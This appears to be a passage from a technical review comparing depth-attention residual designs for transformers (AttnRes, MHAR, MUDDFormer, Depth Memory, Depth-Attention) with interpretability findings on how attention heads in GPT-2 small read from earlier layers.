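Training length is one likely reason for the disagreement. The billion-parameter model in *Delta Attention Residuals* trained for 10,000 steps of about 33,000 tokens, which is roughly 330 million tokens, or a third of a token per parameter. The Kimi Team's 436-million-parameter model trained on 88 billion tokens. The optimiser may also matter. The 48-billion-parameter Kimi model, the final Yandex model and Su's models all used Muon for their weight matrices, while both studies with negative results used AdamW. But AttnRes also gave slight gains in two small models trained with AdamW, and the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

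The gain looks real in the design that the Kimi Team published, given the independent results from Yandex and Su, but the failures show that it is sensitive to details of implementation and training. A gain over the plain residual also shows only that one learned profile is better than fixed weights, not that it is better than several learned profiles.

### When sources are nearly the same

According to *Delta Attention Residuals*, the failures it reports arise because the sources AttnRes reads are running totals, and neighbouring totals become more alike with depth. For example, suppose each sublayer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. After i additions the total has length √i, and its cosine similarity to the next total is √(i/(i+1)). This is 0.71 after one addition and 0.99 after 50, even though the added vectors have zero similarity to one another.

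Sources that are nearly identical get nearly identical scores, whatever the query. If five sources are identical, they get equal weights, so none can get more than 0.2. The profile then looks broad, with up to five effective sources, although the sublayer is in effect reading one vector. This fits the paper's measurements, in which the largest weight fell from about 1.0 in early layers to about 0.2 in deep ones.

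The proposed remedy runs the softmax over what each sublayer or group added, then adds the result to the ordinary running total instead of replacing that total. Models with both changes had lower loss than those with the plain residual, at 3.374 versus 3.391 for around one billion parameters and 2.773 versus 2.858 for 7.6 billion. They had the same short training as the paper's AttnRes models. Because they combine both changes, the results don't show how much each contributed.

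This design is less selective than its largest depth weights, about 0.6 in deep layers, suggest. The running total already contains every source with a weight of one, so a source with a depth weight of 0.6 has a total weight of 1.6. With 20 sources, the weights add up to 21, and the favoured source supplies a share of about 0.08. The sublayer's input is therefore still close to the plain sum, even though the extra read is sharp.

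The diagnosis doesn't fully apply to the Kimi Team's design, whose sources are separate outputs or separate group sums. These can be similar if different layers write similar things, but they don't share most of their terms as running totals do. The paper's account is harder to follow because its appendix says that its version of AttnRes also resets the sum at each group boundary, which would mean that finished groups have no terms in common either.

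The remedy keeps one query per sublayer. A flat or unhelpful profile can come from poor sources, and better sources may improve it without adding more profiles.

### Scoring with fewer coordinates

Su changed how the model scores its sources, again without adding profiles. AttnRes scores a source using every entry of its vector. Low-Rank AttnRes uses only the last few entries, then applies the resulting weight to the whole vector. With a quarter of the entries used for scoring, validation loss fell from 2.800 to 2.780 in a model with one billion parameters and from 2.738 to 2.706 in one with four billion. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 0.40 percentage points in the smaller model and 0.57 in the larger.

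The evidence from the half-billion-parameter model is statistically stronger, because Su trained both versions from three seeds. Scoring with 128 of the 1,024 entries lowered the average loss from 2.973 to 2.944, and the standard deviation across seeds was below 0.002 for both versions. The loss with the plain residual was 2.997, so narrowing the score lowered the loss by 0.029, slightly more than the 0.024 gained by introducing depth attention.

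The profiles also became broader. With 64 entries, the effective number of sources at the last read rose by about half in the model with eight groups and nearly doubled, to 36.90, when every sublayer was a separate source. But breadth doesn't explain the improvement, since some changes that lowered loss made the reads narrower.

Su then looked for signs that Kimi K3 could also manage with fewer coordinates. The model has 186 active queries, 92 before attention modules, 93 before MLPs and one before the final output. (The first query has only the embedding to read, so the model never uses it.) Su squared the entries of each query, divided by their total and took the exponential of the entropy, the same calculation that gives an effective number of sources. The effective number of coordinates averaged about 603 out of 7,168, or 8.4%. Half of the queries were below 370, and the final one was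 at 112. Of all the entries, 45.5% were exactly zero, but nearly all of those zeros came from rounding very small products, so they don't mean that training had set the entries to zero.

A query's effective dimension depends on which axes describe the vector, so a value of 603 doesn't mean that the query needs 603 coordinates. Rotating the axes until one of them lies along the query would reduce its effective dimension to 1 without changing any score. But 186 queries can span at most 186 dimensions, whichever axes are used. Su proves that, under certain conditions on the rest of the model, rotating the whole network can fit all the queries into 186 coordinates without changing any output. The proof relies on each source having a single weight, because rotating the sources before taking their weighted sum then gives the same result as rotating the sum. Su converted six smaller models this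 way, and their loss changed by less than 0.0001. Kimi K3 was too large to test.

A version of Low-Rank AttnRes that measures each source's size from all its entries can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary AttnRes if it has at least as many scoring coordinates as queries. In the half-billion-parameter model, which has 48 queries, that version used 128 coordinates and reached a loss of 2.943, compared with 2.974 for ordinary AttnRes. It had no extra capacity, so the lower loss must come from how the model trains.

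Those who side with the Kimi Team would naturally conclude that a depth profile is easy to choose. A sublayer in Kimi K3 has to distinguish at most nine sources, and a small part of each vector contains enough information to do so. Models improved when they had fewer coordinates for this choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single query is too limited.

The opposite reading is that tying every coordinate to one score does harm. The gradient that reaches source sᵢ through one read shows how this could happen:

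αᵢ g + αᵢ (g · (sᵢ − h)) ∇zᵢ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the sublayer's input h, and zᵢ is the source's score. The first term adjusts the source's content. The second adjusts its score and, in ordinary AttnRes, affects all the entries. A change that improves what one entry carries can therefore alter the weight on all the others. One argument for separate profiles is that smaller scoring units would limit this interference. Su's experiments with separately learned keys, which take the scoring out of the content vector, give this argument some support. With every sublayer as a source and 64 scoring coordinates, the separate keys gave a loss of 2.947, compared with 2.960 when the scores used part of the content vector.

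The evidence for harm is indirect, though. The version that measures size from all the entries keeps some of the link between content and score, yet it did as well as the version that removes the link for most entries. Su also cautions that the formula doesn't establish that the second term harms learning. More importantly, Low-Rank AttnRes still gives every coordinate the same weight, including the three quarters that aren't used in scoring. The gain came from changing how the model computes its one profile, so the first reading needs fewer assumptions. But none of these models could weight coordinates differently, and a second profile might have lowered the loss further.

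## The case for a separate depth profile for each head

Luo and colleagues argue for several depth profiles by analogy with ordinary attention. An attention module with only one head would have to take every kind of information from the same words in the same proportions. They write that transformers have many heads because "one query cannot serve every subspace at once", and argue that the same is true over depth, where AttnRes has only one query per sublayer.

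Luo and colleagues call the result a forced compromise. The harm it does should depend mainly on how much the parts of the vector differ in which layers they would benefit from. They expect these differences to grow with the width of the model, because a wider vector has room for more kinds of information. More tentatively, they suggest that the compromise also does more harm when the sources resemble one another. Their remedy, MHAR, gives each part of the vector its own depth profile.

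### How MHAR works

MHAR first normalizes each source, as AttnRes does. It then cuts the query and the sources into H slices of d/H entries each, where d is the width of the vector. Write qₕ for slice h of the query, sₕᵢ for slice h of source i, and kₕᵢ for the same slice after normalization. Each slice has its own scores, softmax and weighted sum:

zₕᵢ = qₕ · kₕᵢ

αₕᵢ = exp(zₕᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zₕⱼ)

mₕ = Σᵢ αₕᵢ sₕᵢ

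Joining the H results end to end gives a vector of the original width, which becomes the input to the sublayer.

The largest model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch has a width of 1,280 and eight routing heads, so each slice has 160 entries. Together, the eight query slices have 1,280 entries, as many as the single AttnRes query. The amount of arithmetic is also almost the same. MHAR still multiplies each source entry once by a query entry and once by a weight, and the only extra work is computing eight softmaxes instead of one, over at most 73 sources. With one routing head (H = 1), the only slice is the whole vector and the equations are those of AttnRes.

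For a given query, the AttnRes score is the sum of the routing heads' scores, because a dot product over the whole vector is the sum of the dot products over its slices. Exponentiating the scores turns this sum into a product, so the shared profile is the product of the heads' profiles at each source, rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose each vector has four entries, split into two slices of two, and the query is (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5), where the semicolon separates the slices. Every source entry is 1 or −1, so normalization leaves the sources unchanged.

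| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Weight, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Weight, shared query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.488 |
| Source 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Source 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.488 |

Head 1 scores the sources 3, 0 and 0, and head 2 scores them 0, 0 and 3. The shared query scores them 3, 0 and 3.

Suppose the most useful input for this sublayer is (1, 1; 1, 1). Source 1 contains the first half and source 3 contains the second half. MHAR produces (0.91, 0.91; 0.91, 0.91), which has the right direction and is only slightly too short. The shared profile produces (0.02, 0.95; 0.95, 0.02), because sources 1 and 3 have opposite signs in the first and last entries and nearly cancel there.

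A better query can't make the shared profile match the target. Of all sets of three weights that add up to one, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) comes closest, and its squared error is still 1.6, compared with 0.03 when the two heads have separate profiles. Reading source 1 alone would make the first slice exact but leave the second at (1, −1), for a squared error of 4.

### Where the analogy is weaker

In the example, the boundary between slices falls exactly where the useful information divides, but the design doesn't guarantee this. If a feature uses entries on both sides of the boundary, different weights on the two slices change its direction, which is the interference described in the previous section. Attention over tokens has less of this problem because each head has learned matrices that select the directions it reads, while a routing head always works on the same run of entries.

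However, the layers that write the sources are also trained, so they could learn to put a feature's entries in one slice. Narrower slices would make this harder. Luo and colleagues got their best results with four or eight routing heads. They lost part of the gain with 16, and they attribute the loss to splitting features that belong together.

MHAR with eight routing heads can't always reproduce what AttnRes does with a single query. Each routing head scores a source using only its own slice, so if the entries that show which source matters are in slice 1, head 2 can't use them.

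But narrower scoring may help by itself. In a model 1,024 entries wide, each of eight routing heads scores with 128 entries. Su lowered the loss of an AttnRes model of the same width by scoring with 128 entries while keeping a single depth profile. If MHAR does better than AttnRes, the reason could be the separate profiles, the narrower scoring or both.

Every attention head in MHAR still receives the whole joined vector, so MHAR does not give each attention head a separate depth profile, despite its name. Luo and colleagues built another version that comes closer, in which each group of heads that shares keys and values has its own full-width query and its own mixture of the sources. This multiplies the computation needed for routing by the number of groups, but the loss was indistinguishable from MHAR's.

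### How training separates the heads

As in AttnRes, every query starts at zero, so all the routing heads begin with equal weights. Their profiles then diverge because each head receives its own gradient.

Let gₕ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture mₕ. Raising the score of source i increases its weight and takes weight from the other sources in proportion to what they have. This moves the mixture towards source i, at a rate of αₕᵢ (sₕᵢ − mₕ). The effect on the loss is therefore:

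∂L/∂zₕᵢ = αₕᵢ gₕ · (sₕᵢ − mₕ)

Luo and colleagues use the same formula in their GPU code for MHAR. A negative value means that a higher score would lower the loss, so training raises the score. A shared query has only one score per source, and its gradient adds up the slices:

∂L/∂zᵢ = αᵢ Σₕ gₕ · (sₕᵢ − mₕ)

In the example, let the loss be half the squared distance from (1, 1; 1, 1). At the start of training, when every weight is one third, the gradients on the scores are:

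| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Head 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Shared query | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

Head 1 moves towards source 1 and head 2 moves away from it. The shared query follows the sum of these two updates, so it moves towards source 1 only half as strongly as head 1 does. If training continues, the shared profile settles at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). At that point, slice 1 contributes −0.32 to the gradient on source 1's score and slice 2 contributes +0.32, so the total is zero and the profile stops changing, although each slice would do better with a different profile.

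The factor αₕᵢ tends to preserve differences between heads once they develop. A source with almost no weight gets almost no gradient, so a head that has concentrated on one source changes slowly even if another becomes more useful.

Separate heads don't remove every conflict, because a routing head uses the same query for every token, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens. The contributions from tokens that would benefit from different layers can still cancel, unless their sources differ enough for one query to distinguish those tokens.

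### When heads specialise

Heads may learn the same thing for some time before they diverge. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a single attention layer that has to pick out one informative token among others that contain only noise. Each head scores the tokens with its own learned vector, and the model averages the heads' outputs. In one version of the task, part of the signal is always the same and part flips sign from one text to the next. All the heads learn the constant part first and later diverge along the part that flips.

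In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the heads started to learn the constant part after about one unit of training time and separated after about ten. When the signal has several varying parts, the heads learn them in order, starting with the one that varies most. Under an ordinary softmax, each head ends up with a combination of several parts rather than a single one.

The delay occurs because identical heads with identical inputs get identical gradients. Only random differences in the starting weights, or noise from the choice of training examples, can separate them, and these differences take time to grow. MHAR's routing heads also start identical, but they work on different slices, so they can get different gradients from the first step. They might still change in similar ways early on if most slices benefit from, say, more weight on recent outputs.

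The sources may also need time to become different. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with attention but no MLPs, starting from small random weights. They proved that, early in training, corresponding weights in every layer have the same leading form, which depends on simple statistics such as which words tend to follow one another. The layers diverge later. If real models behave similarly, the sources differ little at first, and differences among the heads' depth profiles can matter only after the layers diverge.

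Studies of real models also point to gradual specialisation. Sagitova and colleagues cite work showing that specialised attention heads appeared in stages, often with a sharp change in the loss. They also cite work in which researchers removed many heads with little effect. A routing head can't be redundant in quite this way, because no other head fills its slice.

The evidence on when in training extra routing heads start to hurt is indirect. Luo and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model for a quarter of their usual number of steps and found that adding routing heads, up to eight, always helped. They conclude that splitting the vector hurts only after its parts have specialised. But the improvement exceeded the noise in only one setting, where all the attention heads shared one set of keys and values. Also, the clearest harm in the longer runs appeared at 16 routing heads, more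 than the short runs tested.

### Separate depths for queries, keys and values

Other designs let parts of a layer draw on different depths, and some are older than AttnRes. *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives each transformer block four inputs instead of one. Three supply the queries, keys and values, and the fourth is the residual to which the block adds its outputs. Each input is a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier blocks' outputs. A small MLP computes the weights from the current token's vector. The weights don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. Training starts with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on the rest, so the model begins as an ordinary transformer.

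The paper describes this as a form of multi-head attention over depth with four heads, but all the attention heads in a block share the four inputs. The ordinary transformer with 405 million parameters had a perplexity of 11.68 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). One token-dependent depth read lowered it to 11.09, and four separate reads lowered it to 10.83. Going from one read to four reduced the loss by about 0.024 nats, a little under half the reduction from adding the first read.

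Xiao and colleagues then took their final version, which also moves parameters from early MLPs to later ones, and returned one input at a time to the ordinary residual connection:

| Input without depth access | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.77 |
| Queries | 10.89 |
| Keys | 10.90 |
| Values | 11.05 |
| Residual | 11.14 |

Access to earlier layers therefore helps the values more than the queries or keys. (The paper says that the value stream benefits most of all, but by these figures the residual does.)

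Xiao and colleagues chart how similar each input is to the same input one layer earlier. In an ordinary model with 2.8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity is above 0.97 in the later layers. With MUDDFormer's connections, the inputs differ more from one layer to the next, especially the value inputs. This fits the idea that different roles benefit from different depths, but the chart isn't a depth profile, so it doesn't show which depths those are.

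### Two streams, one overall weight

*Dual Attention Residuals* describes a model with two full-width residual streams, each with its own query and depth softmax. The model weights each stream's earlier states by scoring the corresponding states in the other stream. The sublayer's input is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by a gate that depends on the token. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the two streams came to give more weight to different groups of layers, both before attention modules and before MLPs. The published maps of these weights are averages over eight passages.

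In models with half a billion parameters, AttnRes had a loss of 2.708. A design with two streams that each scored their own history reached 2.678, and a design with two streams that scored each other's history reached 2.653. Each result comes from one training run. These results look like evidence that a layer needs more than one depth profile.

But both profiles apply to the whole vector. Each sublayer writes the same output to both streams, multiplied by one number for each stream. Every later step, including the mixing between streams, the softmax and the gates, also multiplies whole vectors by single numbers. Together, these steps give each earlier output one weight in a later sublayer's input, the same for every entry. The second stream gives the model a more flexible way to set that weight, so the gain is compatible with the Kimi Team's view.

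### A memory in 16 groups

González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, propose a design whose weights do vary across the vector. Their Linear Depth Memory keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a matrix for each token. After each sublayer, the model stores the output v in the matrix under a short key k. Before each sublayer, it retrieves a mixture with a query q. In the simplest version:

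writing: M ← M + v kᵀ

reading: M q = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

The product kᵢ · q is therefore the weight on output i. The full version updates the matrix by recursive least squares, so the matrix remains the best linear fit from the stored keys to the stored outputs. The model divides the vector into 16 groups, each with its own keys and queries, and joins the 16 results, much as MHAR joins its slices.

These reads can't single out layers as freely as a softmax can. In the main models, each key and query has eight entries, so eight numbers determine a group's weights on all the earlier outputs. The residual stream also adds every output with a weight of one.

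At 1.5 billion parameters, validation perplexity was 9.15, compared with 9.26 for Block AttnRes and 9.48 for the plain residual. Little of this improvement seems to come from the separate groups, because González-Martínez and colleagues describe the gains from grouping as small but consistent. Making the queries depend on the token mattered more. In a 400-million-parameter model, using fixed queries instead and removing the gate on each read raised perplexity by 0.19.

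### Separate depths for attention heads

Two further designs apply the idea to attention heads. The simpler one, SkipV1Former, fixes in advance which heads draw on an earlier layer (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections*). In every layer after the first, half of the heads compute their values as usual, and the other half reuse the values of the corresponding heads in layer 1. All the heads still compute their own queries and keys, so a head in layer 20 that reuses values can use everything computed up to layer 19 to select a token, and then carry over information that comes directly from that token's embedding.

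The rationale is that early layers lose detail when they combine neighbouring tokens into a single vector, while the values in layer 1 still have that detail. Wu and colleagues prove that reading those values can help in a simplified setting, where a two-layer model solves a linear regression problem. In language models with 125 to 550 million parameters, their design had a lower loss than the standard transformer and used about a quarter less memory for stored keys and values.

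However, SkipV1Former did no better than ResFormer, an earlier design in which every head blends its current values with those of layer 1. This suggests that access to layer 1 mattered more than dividing the heads between depths. SkipV1Former did use fewer parameters, because it computes only half as many new values in each later layer.

In the other design, the heads' depth weights depend on the token. *Depth-Attention* (Zeng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the usual attention over tokens. At each token, a head compares its query with its own key and with the keys from selected earlier layers at the same token. A softmax turns the scores into weights for mixing the corresponding values. The mixture replaces the head's ordinary value for that token, and later tokens read it. The head's queries and keys stay the same.

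Each head has its own depth weights, except where several heads share keys and values. The model averages the queries of those heads before the depth step, so they share one depth profile. The largest model has 32 attention heads per layer in groups of four, which gives each layer eight depth profiles. Each profile covers few sources because the selected layers are half the model's depth apart. A 48-layer model therefore has at most three to choose from. Smaller gaps gave a slightly higher loss. The earlier values are already mixtures, so a weight on layer 24 includes whatever layer 24 took from the layers below it.

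At three billion parameters, perplexity was 7.25, compared with 7.27 for Block AttnRes and 7.55 for an ordinary transformer. Tests at 500 million parameters help to explain the gain:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 2.2348 |
| Values mixed with equal weights | 2.2153 |
| Values mixed with per-head weights | 2.2115 |
| Keys and values mixed with per-head weights | 2.2198 |
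| Only keys mixed with per-head weights | 2.2354 |

As in MUDDFormer, the values benefit more than the keys. But more than four fifths of the improvement came from mixing the values with equal weight on every depth. The comparison also lacks a version with one learned profile for the whole layer, so it is unclear whether separate profiles for each head were necessary.

The published map of the three-billion-parameter model also can't show whether the heads differ, because Zeng and colleagues averaged the weights over tokens, heads and text samples. It does show deeper layers giving clear weight to earlier ones, with a visible band around the middle of the model.

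## The case that ordinary heads already read from different layers

MHAR and its relatives add machinery to give a layer several depth profiles, but researchers who reverse-engineer language models have reasons to think that layers in ordinary transformers already have them. Each head reads particular directions in the residual sum, so if earlier layers write along different enough directions, the head's weights determine which layers it depends on. This can happen even though no head can select layer 3's output, for example, by its position in the stack. Luo and colleagues write that in a plain residual sum, the outputs of earlier layers are "no longer individually addressable".

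### A profile without depth weights

An attention head's value at a token is W_V x, where x is the residual stream there and W_V is the head's value matrix. Because x is the sum of the sources sᵢ, the value is the sum of the pieces W_V sᵢ. A source's share is how much its piece supplies along the direction of the whole value:

shareᵢ = (W_V sᵢ) · (W_V x) / |W_V x|²

The shares add up to one because the pieces add up to W_V x. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses the same dot products to trace a prediction back through a model's heads and MLPs.

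Suppose an early layer writes (3, 0) and a later one writes (0, 3), so that every head after them receives (3, 3). Two heads in the same layer have value matrices with one row each:

| | Row | From early layer | From later layer | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head C | (1, 0.1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Head D | (0.1, 1) | 0.3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Average | | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

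The average looks like that of a layer with no preference, but the divergence between the heads is 0.39 nats, more than half the maximum for two heads. The difference comes entirely from the two rows of weights.

The rescaling before each sublayer doesn't affect the shares if the researcher holds the scaling factor at the value it had when the model ran. Removing a source would change that factor, so the shares don't predict the exact effect of the removal.

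Shares can also be negative. Head A from the first section, which extracts 6, −2 and 0 from its three sources, has shares of 1.5, −0.5 and 0. Entropy is not defined for negative shares, so calculating an effective number of sources requires using sizes instead.

When the sources' contributions nearly cancel, their shares become very large. Contributions of 10 and −9, for example, sum to 1, so their shares are 10 and −9. Chen and colleagues prevent this by keeping the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Head A's shares then become 0.94, −0.31 and 0, which no longer add up to one. Without this lower limit, their method for finding the influential words in a prompt did about as well as chance.

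A head usually attends to several tokens, so a full value profile has to combine them. The researcher multiplies each token's pieces by the head's attention to that token, sums the results separately for each source, and applies the same formula to the totals.

Queries and keys need their own profiles. For a fixed query q, source i adds q · (W_K sᵢ) to a token's attention score, before division by the square root of the head's width. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a source that adds 5 to every token's score has no effect, but one that adds 5 to a single token's score could decide where the head attends. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much a source's contribution varies from token to token. A single head can thus read its queries, keys and values from three different sets of layers.

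Reading by direction still can't do everything that depth attention can. If one layer writes (2, 1) and a later one writes (−2, 1), the sum is (0, 2), and no matrix applied to that sum can recover the first layer's 2. Depth attention with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give (1.6, 1), which keeps most of it. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a real model. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many MLP neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Luo and colleagues' complaint therefore has some merit where layers share directions, and much less where they don't.

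### Composition and the induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues also proposed scores that estimate, from the weights alone, how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. The matrix W_OV = W_O W_V maps what a head reads to what it writes, where W_O is its output matrix. The matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K turns two tokens' vectors into an attention score. With a prime marking the later head, the scores are:

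query composition = ‖W′_QKᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

key composition = ‖W′_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

value composition = ‖W′_OV W_OV‖ / (‖W′_OV‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each matrix reads only one direction and writes only one, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads. Real heads use dozens of directions, so even unrelated heads score above zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

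"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" applied the scores to a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Only key composition was substantial, and it linked a single first-layer head to some of the second-layer heads. These were induction heads, which continue text that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "red kite" and later "red" again. The first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, so at "kite" it has already written information about "red". When the model reaches the second "red", the induction head's query matches the key at "kite", so the head attends there and copies "kite" into the prediction. It does this even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

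In this circuit the keys depend on the first layer's output, while the queries and values can come straight from the token embedding. Elhage and colleagues also report that most heads in the model took part in no substantial composition. Some second-layer heads therefore seem to rely on a first-layer head while others in the same layer work mainly from the embedding, as the interpretability view would predict. But this comparison rests on the weights of a toy model, and a software bug caused an error in the published diagram of the scores, which Elhage and colleagues later corrected. Independent evidence supports the reported behaviour of the induction heads, but the claim about the other second-layer heads lacks such support.

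Scores based only on weights divide out the size of each matrix, so a head that writes very little can score as high as one that writes a lot. They can't show whether real text ever makes the earlier head write along the shared direction, or whether the later head attends to the token where the earlier head did so. They also ignore any MLPs between the two heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

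In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) intervened on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, to find out which connections it uses. They gave it sentences that stopped just before a recipient's name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

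Their method, path patching, tests whether one head affects another directly:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names.
2. Run the original again with the first head's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head's output held at its original value. Record the query, key or value that the second head would now compute.
3. Run the original once more, changing only that query, key or value, and measure how far the model's preference for the right name moves.

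Holding the other heads fixed rules out routes through a third head. The MLPs between the two heads still respond to the signal, so the measured effect includes their contribution.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. The table gives its main connections. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both counts start from zero.

| Role | Heads | Input tested | Heads that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
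| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Keys | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Values | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Name-moving | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 detect a repeated one. The inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John", and the name-moving heads then avoid attending to that position and copy "Mary".

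The name-moving heads' queries depend on layers 7 and 8, but their values can be computed from much earlier content. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream just after the first MLP and applied each name-moving head's value and output matrices to it. The name at that position was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This shows that early content is enough for the copying, although it doesn't measure where the values come from when the whole model runs. MUDDFormer has a similar division by design, since its queries and values read separately from earlier layers.

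Chen and colleagues found that the name-moving heads' queries and keys also differ in which earlier heads contribute most to them. Leaving out layer 0, they ranked attention heads by their contribution to each input. The inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 for the queries but only 10 for the keys. The ranking requires one run of the model and no altered sentence, but it measures contributions, not the effects of an intervention.

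### Narrow channels between layers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the simple composition scores were not reliably higher for pairs of heads known to interact in this GPT-2 small circuit than for random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.

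Scoring one component at a time gave a much clearer signal. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head when paired with head 9.9. Two components of head 3.0 stood out in the same way for head 7.9, four layers later. But a missing signal in the weights doesn't rule out a connection. No component stood out for the connection from head 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5, although path patching shows that head 4.11 affects the induction heads' keys.

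Merullo and colleagues edited the weights to confirm that the channels matter. They measured the difference between head 9.9's attention to the right name and its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring component from a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though the deletion had little effect in head 7.3. The difference was about 0.7 in the unmodified model, 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head, and 0.04 when they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value.

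This is also a problem for the share formula. One source can supply most of a head's value while the signal that matters comes from another source and occupies one or two of the 64 dimensions. A depth profile based on size could miss that signal.

Later work supports the idea that heads use few directions at a time. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traced attention scores in GPT-2 small on 256 prompts of the same kind and found that only a few earlier heads contributed much to each score. According to *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a head's singular vectors align, under some conditions, with the features it uses. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head as a gate that passes information only when two tokens match a pair of directions in W_QK and the attended token also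 matches a direction that W_OV reads. Even a large output from an earlier layer has no influence on the head if it lies along none of these directions.

Analysing weights this way is harder in many newer models, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. Merullo and colleagues note that this rotation prevents them from calculating query and key scores cleanly. Splitting the scores the model computes on actual text avoids the problem.

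*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests query, key and value links between all pairs of GPT-2 heads in different layers, a total of 28,512 candidates. Of these, 1,051 passed a test designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the selected links. The median link spanned five layers, compared with four for all candidate pairs, and the proportion of linked pairs roughly doubled with distance. Head 4.11 was the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head. Reading from well below the previous layer is therefore normal in this model. But the median pools links from the whole network, so it doesn't show how much heads in the same layer differ in which layers they read from.

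### Two heads in the same layer

None of these studies shows that two heads in one layer take their main inputs from different layers. Wang and colleagues come close, since two of their inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, are both in layer 8. But they patched the inputs to all four inhibition heads together, so their results don't show whether these two differ in which layers they read from.

The nearest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had earlier used path patching to find seven heads that read their values from MLPs 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues ranked everything that feeds those values, leaving out the embedding and layer 0. For head 5.5, the highest-ranked of the three MLPs had a median rank of 3. For head 5.1, in the same layer, that median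 rank was 14, below attention heads in layers 1 and 2. The two heads seem to draw on different components, but those components are at much the same depth. When layer 0 was included, the three MLPs ranked lower for both heads.

Two heads can also do different things while reading from the same depth. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a model with one layer and two heads. One head adds up signals from the two names, and the other emphasises the contrast between them. Both can read only the embeddings, because the model has no earlier layer.

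The same caution applies to studies of where different kinds of heads sit. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested GPT-2 Large on 100 questions that require an intermediate fact, such as a person's country on the way to that country's head of state. Heads that mainly helped restore the intermediate fact tended to sit earlier than those that mainly helped restore the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) measures how strongly heads' query and value matrices align with small subspaces that carry information about the answer, and finds the best-aligned heads in later layers. We would expect a head to come after the computation it needs, but its position doesn't show whether two heads in the same late layer both depend on that computation, or whether one depends on it while the other uses the embedding.

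A model with many similar heads in one layer might offer a better test. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained such a model in *Through the Bottleneck*, with 24 layers, 114 million parameters and eight heads per layer. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, leaving three heads in that layer with other roles. The heads that attended most strongly to the previous token were in layers 2, 3 and 10. Patching the same earlier outputs separately into each layer-12 head would show whether the induction heads depend on different layers from the other three.

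But this model's design may limit how much its heads can differ. It uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the 512-entry stream into 128 numbers and computes every head's values, and most of its keys, from those. All the heads in a layer therefore draw on the same 128 directions. S and colleagues suspect that this shared compression is also why the induction heads formed in one layer.

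### From tokens to features

Recent tools can show what a head responds to in much larger models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the stream with a recognisable meaning. Their method explained why a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word "a", which made no sense from the words alone.
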